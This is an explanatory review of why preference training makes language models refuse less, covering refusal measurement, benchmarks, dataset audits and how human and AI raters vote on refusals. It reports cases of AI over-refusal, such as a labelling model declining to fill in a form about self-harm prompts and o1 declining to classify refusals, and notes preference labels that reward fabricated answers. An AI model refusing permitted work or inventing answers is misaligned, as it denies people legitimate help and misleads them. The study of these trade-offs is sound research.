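# Why preference training makes a language model comply rather than refuse: analysing the data and the objective

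## Preference pairs, refusals and how a change in refusal is measured

A language model becomes an assistant in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled habit of answering or declining questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train it to reproduce example answers to a collection of prompts. If the examples include refusals of harmful requests, the model also learns to refuse. The model saved at the end of this stage is called the SFT checkpoint.

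The next stage, preference training, uses preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has labelled better (the chosen response) and the other worse (the rejected response). Training makes responses like the chosen one more likely relative to responses like the rejected one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the labels, then train the assistant to score well with it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, measuring change against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

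Which response counts as better depends on the rater's criterion. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, built DPO data by running 27 models on 144 tool-using tasks and having evaluator models score every attempt separately for safety and for helpfulness. The same two attempts can therefore appear in both the safety data and the helpfulness data with the "preferred" and "rejected" labels swapped.

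After preference training, a model often answers requests that it used to refuse. This can be an improvement, since some of the old refusals were mistakes, but it can also be a loss of safety. To tell which has happened, researchers first have to decide what to count.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response that declines the main thing the user asked for, and compliance is a response that attempts it. Harmful compliance is compliance with a request that the model should decline. Over-refusal is refusal of a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of Llama 2, which declined to help harm "any living being" when asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). *XSTest* (2023), the paper behind a standard test of over-refusal, attributes such errors to oversensitivity to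 particular words and phrases.

Refusing is also not always safe. In one task from Plaut's experiments, an agent is asked to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be among the most dangerous responses.

Many responses fall between refusal and compliance, and some developers now train models to produce them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The paper starts from a weakness in o3, an earlier model trained to either refuse or comply. When two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. Its decision depended mostly on the apparent intent of the request and little on what the answer would contain.

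Safe-completion training teaches the model to respond in one of three ways: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The reward during reinforcement learning is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward and a bare refusal gets little. In a controlled comparison that varied only the safety training, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, while safety stayed about the same. Safety improved on dual-use prompts, where the same information can serve legitimate and harmful ends.

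This makes it hard to sort responses into just refusals and non-refusals. A model that moves from flat refusals to careful partial answers may show a lower refusal rate with no loss of safety. A refusal with suggestions attached still declines the main request, so it counts as a refusal under the definition above. A high-level answer to a request for exact figures is a judgement call, and researchers classify such responses differently. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sort responses into six classes and count "safe help" as a non-refusal. A human rater checked 105 of their labels and agreed with 72, and most of the disagreements involved safe help. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a rubric with direct refusals, indirect refusals and answers, and counts both kinds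 of refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work that trains models towards explanations and safer alternatives, so responses between refusal and full compliance will keep appearing.

### Which prompts to use

HarmBench measures how often a model fulfils harmful requests, and the version that Gupta and Tanwisuth used has 400 of them. SORRY-Bench measures this too and comes with its own judge model. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both. XSTest also tests whether a model refuses safe prompts. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so it gives a refusal rate for each kind.

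Over-refusal and harmful compliance both need to be measured because one rate barely predicts the other. Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, with some toxic ones included, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the toxic ones. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refused only 0.3% of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 30% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.8% and 0.2%), and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both (41% and 12%).

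Those models are mostly one or more generations old, and there is less evidence on newer systems. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that three commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 3.4% and 5.5% of SORRY-Bench requests, while two small open reasoning models did so for more than half. They did not test over-refusal.

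In the same audit, two judge models from different families agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.36). Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on a hate-speech benchmark was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. Changing the judge can produce a tenfold difference on its own, so a comparison of two checkpoints needs the same judge for both.

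### The same prompts before and after

To measure a change in refusal, researchers give the same prompts to the SFT checkpoint and to the checkpoint after preference training, with the same generation settings and method of detecting refusals, and subtract one refusal rate from the other. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, call the difference refusal erosion. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from early in its pretraining, trained it on another 500 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), fine-tuned it on examples that included refusals, and then ran DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset with AI-generated scores.

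The SFT checkpoint refused about 90% of harmful requests. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 12 percentage points on AdvBench and 33 on BeaverTails, both sets of harmful requests, and by 52 on the unsafe prompts of XSTest. A crude detector identified refusals by looking for ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", in the first 300 characters of each response. But WildGuard, a classifier that identifies refusals by meaning, gave the same result on 97–99% of responses.

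A model's final refusal rate depends on both its starting rate and how much DPO lowered it, so measuring the change requires subtracting one rate from the other. In a replication on another small model, Pythia-1B, Lu and colleagues compared a version trained on safety-related text late in pretraining with one trained on web text instead. After DPO, the safety version's refusal rate was 10 points higher, at 69% against 59%. It had started almost 5 points lower, so DPO lowered its rate by about 15 points less.

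The measured change in refusal also depends on which checkpoints are compared. Latif and colleagues tested the released stages of OLMo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench. In the branch trained for extended reasoning, the share of unsafe answers fell from 8.9% after SFT to 7.6% at the end of training, but DPO had raised it before reinforcement learning brought it down. DPO also raised the rate in the ordinary Instruct branch, which went from 3.0% after SFT to 3.9% at the end. The choice of benchmark can even reverse the direction of the change. On AILuminate, another set of harmful requests, the reasoning branch's rate rose from 13.8% after SFT to 15.3% at the end.

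This kind of check is possible for only a few models, because developers seldom release intermediate checkpoints (*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, 2025). Most of the evidence therefore comes from a handful of open projects.

### A lower threshold for answering, or worse discrimination

Two changes could explain a fall in refusals of harmful requests. The model may have become more willing to answer all requests, including harmless ones, or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Measuring only the refusal rate on harmful prompts does not distinguish between these changes.

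Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to human judgements, separates the two. Imagine that every request produces some level of apparent harmfulness inside the model, and that the model refuses whenever the level passes a threshold. Harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones, and let z convert a rate into standard normal units (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). Then:

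- discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is the distance between the two curves;
- the threshold, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], is the position of the cut-off, and a higher c means fewer refusals.

The figures below are invented for illustration. In both "after" rows, refusals of harmful prompts fall from 90% to 75%.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Discrimination d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
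| Before preference training | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After, case A | 75% | 8% | 2.08 | 0.37 |
| After, case B | 75% | 41% | 0.90 | −0.22 |

In case A the distance between the curves barely changes, from 2.12 to 2.08, and nearly all of the change is in the threshold. The model has lost some refusals it should have kept, but also more than half of its over-refusals. In case B the threshold stays the same and discrimination falls sharply. A test with only harmful prompts would show the same 15-point loss for both models.

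The same picture explains the near-zero correlation in the audit. Within one model, if only the refusal threshold changes, fewer over-refusals mean more compliance with harmful requests. But models also differ in how well they discriminate between harmful and harmless requests, and that can hide the trade-off completely.

There is good evidence that thresholds move easily. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. In all 13 models, the threshold was lower under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering (average c of 0.30 against 0.55). Discrimination changed much less, and less consistently. It differed widely between models, from about 1.0 for a DeepSeek-R1 distillation to 3.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the last two estimates are based on samples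 of 28 to 30 requests. The study involved no training, so it doesn't show what DPO shifts.

Lu and colleagues come closer to addressing that question, but their results are mixed. In the OLMo 2 experiments, the version with late safety text kept 11 points more of its refusals of toxic prompts than the web-text version, and 13 points more of its refusals of borderline but harmless prompts. This looks mainly like a difference in refusal threshold. In the Pythia replication, the two versions over-refused at the same rate after DPO, about 38%, but the safety version refused more harmful requests, which looks more like better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests.

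The method assumes the two bell curves, and its results are imprecise when samples are small. With XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, each d′ in case A would have a standard error of about 0.15, so the drop from 2.12 to 2.08 is well within sampling error, and a real drop of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* adds a useful check that doesn't assume the curves. Within each set of prompts, it compares the number of requests that switched from answer to refusal with the number that switched from refusal to answer.

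### What could cause the loss

Four explanations are worth testing, and more than one may hold for the same model:

- The preference data may contain very few pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies, so that nothing in this stage of training sustains the refusals learned in SFT.
- The data may contain such pairs, but with the compliant response labelled better.
- The training objective may reduce refusals even where the labels favour them, since DPO rewards the gap between two responses and does not require the chosen one to become more likely.
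- The model may have arrived with a habit of refusing that was already fragile because of its earlier training.

Preference labels that disfavour refusals cannot fully explain why models refuse less after training. Lu and colleagues also trained their SFT checkpoint by reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two integers, a task with no preference pairs and nothing to refuse. The web-text version still lost 17 points of refusal on harmful requests. Earlier training also mattered. Under identical SFT and DPO, the OLMo 2 version with safety text late in pretraining lost 24 points on average, while the web-text version lost 32. But that advantage shrank to about half a point when they added the same amount of text to a checkpoint already trained on about 4 trillion tokens. A small difference in the last pretraining text is therefore unlikely to explain much in a fully pretrained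 model, and the preference data are a better place to start looking.

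## Counting refusals in a preference dataset

The number of refusals in a preference dataset is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. That depends more on what the raters compared each refusal with and which response they labelled better.

An auditor first classifies each prompt in the dataset as harmful, harmless or borderline. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller is borderline, because it could come from a nurse or from someone in crisis. The auditor then classifies both responses to each prompt as refusals, partial answers or compliance, and counts every combination of responses for each kind of prompt, split by which response is chosen. These counts give the dataset's refusal coverage, which is the number of refusal-compliance pairs (one response refuses, the other complies) for each kind of prompt and how often each side is chosen.

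The table shows the result for an invented dataset of 10,000 pairs. The example leaves out borderline prompts and partial answers to keep it short.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Pairs (invented) | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Compliance | 60 | To refuse such requests |
| Harmful | Compliance | Refusal | 90 | To answer such requests |
| Harmful | Refusal | Refusal | 50 | Which way of refusing is better |
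| Harmful | Compliance | Compliance | 200 | Which harmful answer is better |
| Harmless | Refusal | Compliance | 20 | To refuse such requests |
| Harmless | Compliance | Refusal | 300 | To answer such requests |
| Harmless | Compliance | Compliance | 9,280 | Which answer is better |

Only 470 pairs contain one refusal and one compliant response, and the compliant response is chosen in 390 of them (83%). A plain count of refusals would miss this. It would find 570 refusals among the 20,000 responses, and a refusal as the chosen response for 110 of the 400 harmful prompts, which looks like a small amount of safety training.

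The 83% also combines harmless and harmful prompts. Of those 390 pairs, 300 have harmless prompts, where a developer would want the refusal to lose. Even if every label on a harmful prompt favoured refusing, the refusal would still lose in 64% of the refusal-compliance pairs. The worrying result is that the refusal also lost in 90 of the 150 pairs with harmful prompts. Because most labels favour compliance on both kinds of prompt, training on them gives a model little incentive to distinguish the two and some incentive to answer more prompts of both kinds.

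Preference training compares two responses to the same prompt, so the pairs outside those 470 provide less information about refusing. When both responses comply with a harmful request, the label can indicate which is less bad, but even a more careful rater couldn't choose a refusal, because neither response is one. When both responses refuse, the model can learn tone and wording from the comparison but not whether to refuse, although training on such pairs can lower refusal rates as a side effect.

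Partial answers need their own category. If the chosen response to a harmful request stays general and the rejected one gives full instructions, the pair trains the model towards safer behaviour. In a table with only refusals and non-refusals, both responses would count as compliant.

### Detecting the refusals

Few auditors can read 20,000 responses, so most use software to find the refusals. The easiest method is to search for stock phrases, which works well when the phrases match the way the model refuses. Lu and colleagues searched for ten phrases, and their results agreed almost perfectly with a trained classifier's, but the models they tested were small and had all learned to refuse from similar examples.

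In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) present a method for preserving refusals under more random sampling. It relies on a list of refusal openings, some taken from each model's own earlier refusals. The researchers ran seven open models on 2,650 prompts and treated the majority verdict of three safety classifiers as correct. The list missed 2.5% of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, 20.3% of those by Qwen2.5-7B, and between 2.7% and 9.8% of those by each of the other five models.

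Qwen2.5-7B usually refuses in ordinary wording. On the plainly harmful requests of one benchmark, 87 of its 91 refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The list and the classifiers disagreed on 2.5% of that benchmark's prompts, but on 10.5% of those from WildJailbreak, which includes requests disguised to get past a model's training. Most of the refusals that the list missed opened with deflection, pushback or wording that was not on the list. Only 4.3% began as if complying and declined later.

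The list also wrongly flagged up to 1.9% of non-refusals, depending on the model and benchmark. Even a small error rate matters because compliant answers vastly outnumber refusals in most preference data. In the invented dataset, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would make about 190 pairs of compliant answers look like refusal-compliance pairs. If those errors fell equally on chosen and rejected responses, the share of refusal-compliance pairs in which the refusal was rejected would appear to drop from 83% to under 74%, and the number of harmless prompts with a preferred refusal would appear to rise from 20 to about 110.

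A phrase list tuned to one task can do much better on that task. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, studied how models respond to users of different backgrounds, and built their list from responses to 250 of their own prompts. When they checked 504 responses by hand, they found that the list had produced no false alarms and had a recall of 98.5%. But it includes "please provide" and "provide the full prompt", because the model often asked for more text when it should have completed a sentence. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses they counted as refusals were explicit refusals. In a general preference dataset, the same list would also flag ordinary clarifying questions.

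Unusual wording causes less trouble for trained classifiers such as WildGuard. Language-model judges are even more flexible because an auditor can give them a rubric that includes partial answers, but their judgments of those answers are unreliable, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's check against a human rater showed.

Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, compared trained classifiers and judges on a harder task, naming the reason for a refusal from a list of categories. They measured how often each method matched the majority of four human annotators, where guessing would give 6–8%:

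| Method | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Small trained classifier (BERT) | 37.0% |
| Classifier on top of a large embedding model | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 51.1% |
| Mistral Large as judge | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B as judge | 27.0% |

The embedding classifier cost about half a cent per thousand refusals, compared with roughly $10 for GPT-4o. These are 2024 models, and newer judges would probably do better, but the task itself is also hard. In a sample that von Recum and colleagues picked for variety, all four annotators agreed on a single category for only 27% of the refusals. The researchers also couldn't test OpenAI's o1, because it often refused to classify refusals.

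For a dataset like the invented one, a sensible compromise is to run a classifier first and then read all 470 refusal-compliance pairs by hand. The auditor should also read the 200 harmful prompts with two apparently compliant answers, since any refusal the classifier missed is likely to be among them.

### Refusing because it cannot, or because it should not

The categories in that comparison come from a taxonomy of 16 that divides refusals into two broad groups. A model may refuse on principle, because the request involves something illegal, dangerous information, someone's privacy, copyrighted text or explicit content, or because the developer's instructions forbid it. Or it may be unable to help because it can't produce images, it lacks the skill, the request concerns an event after its training data ended, nobody knows the answer, or the user asked for a bug fix without including the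 code. The groups overlap; for example, a text-only model asked for a gory picture has both kinds of reason to decline.

Von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals by searching public datasets for text similar to known examples. They used GPT-4o to propose a category for each refusal, and one human annotator checked it. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and most of the rest from instruction datasets such as OpenOrca. None of the refusals concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some makers of public datasets had filtered out refusals to produce models that don't refuse. The collection consists of single responses, so it shows what kinds of refusal exist in public data but not how often raters prefer them.

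The distinction between safety refusals and inability refusals matters most for the harmless prompts. In the 300 invented pairs where a refusal was rejected, if the rejected response declined to explain how to kill a Python process, the label corrects an over-refusal. If it said the model had no access to today's share prices, and the chosen response made up a price, the label rewards fabrication. In the 20 pairs where a refusal was chosen, the refusals could likewise be mistakes or honest admissions that the model couldn't do the task. An auditor who wants to explain lost safety refusals should therefore count inability refusals separately.

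### What an audit of HH-RLHF found

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), published in 2022, is among the most widely used public preference datasets. Crowdworkers collected it in two parts. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and then marked the more harmful of the two. The dataset labels the other response as chosen, even if it was also harmful. Anthropic deliberately did not define "harmful" for the crowdworkers.

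Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the chosen side of the harmless part. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random sample of 4,200, a tenth of the total, by hand:

- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the topic was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful: the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
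- 43.7% were harmful, and won only because the alternative was worse.

Each conversation got one label. When two people labelled the same 400 conversations, they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the overall proportions barely changed. The 11.8% is therefore a fair estimate of how common acceptable responses are, though the label on any single conversation is less reliable.

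So at most about one in eight chosen responses in the "harmless" data was a proper refusal. Most pairs with a harmful chosen response probably belong in the row for two compliant answers. Chehbouni and colleagues didn't classify the rejected responses, so their figures can't fill in the whole table. An acceptable response might have been preferred to a harmful answer, which would teach the model to refuse, or to a clumsier refusal.

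They also automated the labelling with a BERT classifier trained on their annotations. It correctly labelled 81% of harmful and 79% of unhelpful responses, but only 52% of acceptable ones, the category that matters most for refusal coverage.

Chehbouni and colleagues tested what models learn from the data using three older base models with little or no safety training (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B). They fine-tuned each on the chosen responses and then ran DPO. Models trained on the helpful part alone refused 0.1–1.4% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Models trained on the full dataset refused 44–63% of them, but also refused 16–34% of the safe prompts.

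The models refused surprisingly often given how few proper refusals the dataset contained. This is partly because they had learned from the unhelpful responses to say that they were sorry but didn't understand, and the detector, which looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", would count some of those replies as refusals. The models were also fine-tuned on the chosen responses before DPO, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the comparisons.

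The topics of the prompts also affected refusals. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts mentioning African Americans and 30% of those mentioning young people. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all groups. A single row for harmful prompts would hide this pattern, so it is worth also breaking refusal coverage down by topic.

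### Labelling by written rules

All these counts depend on judgements about what a prompt asks for and whether a refusal was warranted. When a person or a judge model labels a pair directly, those judgements are usually not recorded. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, propose Symbolic Preference Labeling, which records them. A language model answers ten narrow questions about each prompt and response, and fixed rules turn the answers into a label.

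Six of these attributes describe the prompt. One is its topic, which can be benign, out of scope, or one of eight sensitive subjects such as self-harm, violence, or chemistry and biology. Three record whether the user frames the request as learning, history or fiction, and two record whether the user asks for a specific method or for ordered steps. The other four attributes record whether the response mainly refuses, gives substantive information, includes caveats, or points to resources such as a crisis line.

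A request counts as "framed" if any of the three framings applies, and as "operational" if it asks for a method or steps. An answer is "substantive" if it gives useful content and is not mainly a refusal. The rules (there is no R4) are:

| Rule | Prompt | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Benign topic | Refusal | Unjustified refusal |
| R6 | Benign topic | Substantive answer | Helpful compliance |
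| R2 | Sensitive, framed, not operational | Refusal | Unjustified refusal |
| R7 | Sensitive, framed, not operational | Substantive answer | Helpful compliance |
| R3 | Sensitive and operational | Refusal | Justified refusal |
| R5 | Sensitive and operational | Substantive answer | Harmful compliance |
| R8 | Any | Neither refusal nor substantive | Partial compliance |
| R9 | Self-harm, unless framed and not operational | Refusal with resources | Justified refusal |

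A fixed ranking of the verdicts then determines which response is preferred. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. If both responses get the same verdict, or either one fits no rule, the pair gets no label.

Lyu and Rahmani applied this to responses that one model had written under three instructions, ranging from direct to extremely cautious. Of 481 candidate pairs, 465 received a label. Because the attributes are recorded, refusal coverage is easy to calculate. The refusal is rejected in 375 of the labelled pairs (81%), close to the share in the invented dataset. It is rejected in all 282 pairs on benign topics but preferred in 90 of the 183 on sensitive topics.

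They then trained Gemma-4-12B on the 465 pairs using DPO, with five random seeds. Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, and refusals of toxic prompts fell from 86.1% to 85.0%. In signal detection terms, the threshold for refusing rose by about 0.08 and discrimination by about 0.06, so the model became slightly more willing to answer and perhaps slightly better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. They detected refusals by matching phrase patterns in the first 400 characters of each response, so these figures don't measure whether the answers were safe.

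Comparing two sets of labels on the same pairs is more informative. In an earlier version, the labelling model read each prompt with one of its responses, and in 291 of the 481 candidate pairs its description of the prompt changed with the response. This is a good reason to classify prompts before looking at the responses. When the model read only the prompt, 65 of the 465 labels reversed, which swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. Models trained on the earlier labels refused 43.8% of the harmless prompts, a measurable 3 points more than models trained on the new ones, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts.

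### Why a label that can be recomputed may still be wrong

Anyone with the stored attributes, the rules and the ranking can reproduce all 465 labels without calling a language model again. Lyu and Rahmani also used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules can give different verdicts on the same attributes. Neither check shows that the labels are right, because the rules would produce consistent labels even if the stored attributes were wrong.

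The attribute labels are one source of error. Lyu and Rahmani compared the labelling model, Llama-3.3-70B, with the most common answer of six human raters on 200 prompts. The model matched that answer 94% of the time on whether a request asked for a specific method, but only 76% on whether it asked for ordered steps and 78% on whether it was framed as learning. Most of the errors on steps and learning were false positives, where the model marked an attribute as present and the raters did not (43 for steps and 36 for learning). The raters saw no responses, so nobody has checked the four response attributes, including the one that marks a refusal.

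However, the error rate for attributes can differ from the error rate for labels. If the model wrongly marks a question about a sensitive topic as asking for steps, the rules can classify a good answer as harmful compliance and reverse the preference. Of the 465 labels, 109 involved prompts marked as asking for steps, but removing that mark reversed only two of them, mostly because the same prompts also asked for a specific method. The topic has a much larger effect, since changing it from benign to sensitive would reverse 133 of 282 labels. Lyu and Rahmani also had two other language models assign the prompt attributes. With the first, 40 labels reversed and another 29 disappeared because no rule applied. With the second, 46 reversed and 10 disappeared.

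Some prompts never reach the rules because the labelling model refuses to label them. It returned valid answers for 192 of the 200 rated prompts (96%). For the other eight, it declined to discuss self-harm and recommended professional help, although its only task was to fill in a form. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as both harmful and about self-harm, so more than a third of that group went missing. The model completed the form for all 19 self-harm prompts that only looked harmful. No prompt in the training data caused this failure, but only 10 of the 465 pairs concern self-harm. In a larger dataset, the same behaviour would remove harmful prompts on the topic where a warranted refusal matters most, and keep the harmless ones.

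The rules can also be wrong. Under these definitions, "How do I safely dispose of old medicines?" has a sensitive topic, drugs, and asks for a method. Rule R5 would therefore label a useful answer as harmful compliance, and R3 would label a refusal as justified. R5 also doesn't distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe alternative, so it would penalise many of the careful partial answers that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give.

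The published counts suggest that this happened. The rules preferred a refusal in 90 pairs, but only 73 of the 465 pairs have prompts from collections of harmful requests. At least 17 of the 90 refusals are therefore responses to prompts that their source datasets list as harmless. An auditor who accepted the recorded verdicts would count them as warranted refusals, but some may be the over-refusal that the method was meant to reduce.

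## How human and AI raters judge refusals

If raters usually prefer an answer to a refusal, collecting more refusal-compliance pairs from them only trains the model more strongly to comply. So it matters who the raters are and which responses they prefer.

Much of the public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a website where visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie.

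### How Arena users vote

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with one prompt and two responses. He separated ethical refusals from technical ones, roughly the earlier distinction between refusing on principle and being unable to help. He also counted disclaimers, where the response raises a concern or limitation but attempts the task.

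To find refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained RoBERTa-Large, a small language model, to reproduce his labels. The model matched his labels on 88% of the responses he held back for testing. All the labelled responses came from pairs in which at least one response contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so the 88% doesn't measure how well the model finds refusals in unusual wording.

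| Response | Number | Win | Loss | Tie | Win against a normal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals did worst. After Pasch controlled for model, response length and similarity to the prompt, ethical refusals were associated with a win rate 37 points lower, and technical refusals with one 21 points lower. Ties usually provide no training signal, because a preference pair needs a winner. Excluding ties, ethical refusals lost 86% of their comparisons and technical refusals lost 74%.

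Responses with a disclaimer, which voice a concern and then help, did much better than refusals and only slightly worse than normal answers. Training on votes like these would therefore push a model from refusing towards answering with a caveat, whether or not the answer is safe.

Raters may prefer an invented answer to a technical refusal. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations (false answers presented as fact).

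### What softens the penalty

The wording of a refusal can improve its ratings somewhat. Pasch found that ethical refusals had a win rate 9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in length, and 1.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in similarity to the prompt. For technical refusals, the same increase in similarity went with a win rate 2.5 points higher, and length had no clear effect. Nine points would double the win rate of a typical ethical refusal to about 17%, which is still less than half that of a normal response. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, explanations also raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals, from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants' average satisfaction across all responses remained slightly below that of people who saw no refusals.

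Refusals do only modestly better when the prompt is sensitive. Pasch ran every prompt that drew an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged 30% of them as sensitive. Refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. Excluding ties, they lost about 80% on flagged prompts and 89% on the others. The difference may be partly an artefact, because Pasch's comparison doesn't hold the opposing response fixed. Both models are more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, so a refusal of a flagged prompt is less likely to be compared with an answer.

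He also gives rates by topic. Refusals did best on hate speech and illegal activity (15–17%) and worst on sexual and violent content (5%), but I would not rely on these figures.

The rates for "illicit" and "illicit violent" prompts are identical, as are those for "sexual" and "violence". These matches may be a reporting error, since the numbers of prompts differ widely.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) suggests why the prompt matters so little. The way a model responded, from full compliance to various kinds of refusal, explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Labels from raters like these provide little information about which requests deserve a refusal. In the signal detection terms used earlier, they could raise a model's threshold for refusing but would do little to improve its discrimination.

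### Votes, behaviour and what users choose to ask

Users lose nothing by voting against a refusal, so their votes may overstate how much they mind it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. His method relies on randomness in how models generate text, which makes the same model sometimes refuse and sometimes answer nearly identical prompts.

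Thirteen combinations of model and dataset gave precise estimates. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no detectable effect. The aversion to refusals therefore extends beyond Arena, but it varies a lot between models and groups of users.

Refusals can also influence which prompts end up in the data. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted a discrete choice model to Arena votes. Researchers use this kind of model to estimate what people value from their choices, assuming that people pick the option they value most. This one covers both whether a user submits a risky prompt and which language model they then prefer, given that either might refuse.

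One study found that proprietary models give better responses and have larger market shares, but also refuse more often. Their refusals let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. If all models had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones.

The first part of the model matters most for preference data. If people who expect a refusal stop asking risky questions or ask them elsewhere, the votes on responses to risky prompts come only from users who still ask. Those users want an answer, and other people it might affect don't get a vote.

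### Language models as raters

Many developers use language models to label preference data because models are cheaper than human raters. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same Arena comparisons. Each model saw the prompt and the two anonymous responses, then chose the better response or declared a tie.

| Rater | Ethical refusals: win rate | Without ties | Technical refusals: win rate | Without ties |
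|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% | 14% | 16% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 38% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 32% | 24% | 27% |

The raw win rates exaggerate the difference, because users declared far more ties than the judges. With ties excluded, ethical refusals still won more than twice as often with either judge as with users, while technical refusals did only slightly better with the judges. After controlling for length, similarity and the opposing response, the penalty for an ethical refusal was 32 points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. Pasch calls this gap between judges and users a moderation bias. He suggests that the judges' own safety training led them to rate such refusals more highly, though he can't confirm the cause from his data.

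Replacing the users' votes with GPT-4o's labels would therefore make the dataset penalise refusals much less, even with the same responses. The dataset would still favour compliance overall, since GPT-4o preferred the other response over the refusal in 62% of the decided comparisons. Training on AI labels can still make a model lose refusals, as Lu and colleagues' results with the AI-scored UltraFeedback data showed.

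Pasch is concerned about a feedback loop in which models trained to refuse go on to reward refusals in the next generation, whatever users think. He takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right. His study covers two AI judges from 2024 with a general-purpose prompt. A developer who gave a judge specific instructions about refusals could get quite different labels.

### Finding preferences without choosing them in advance

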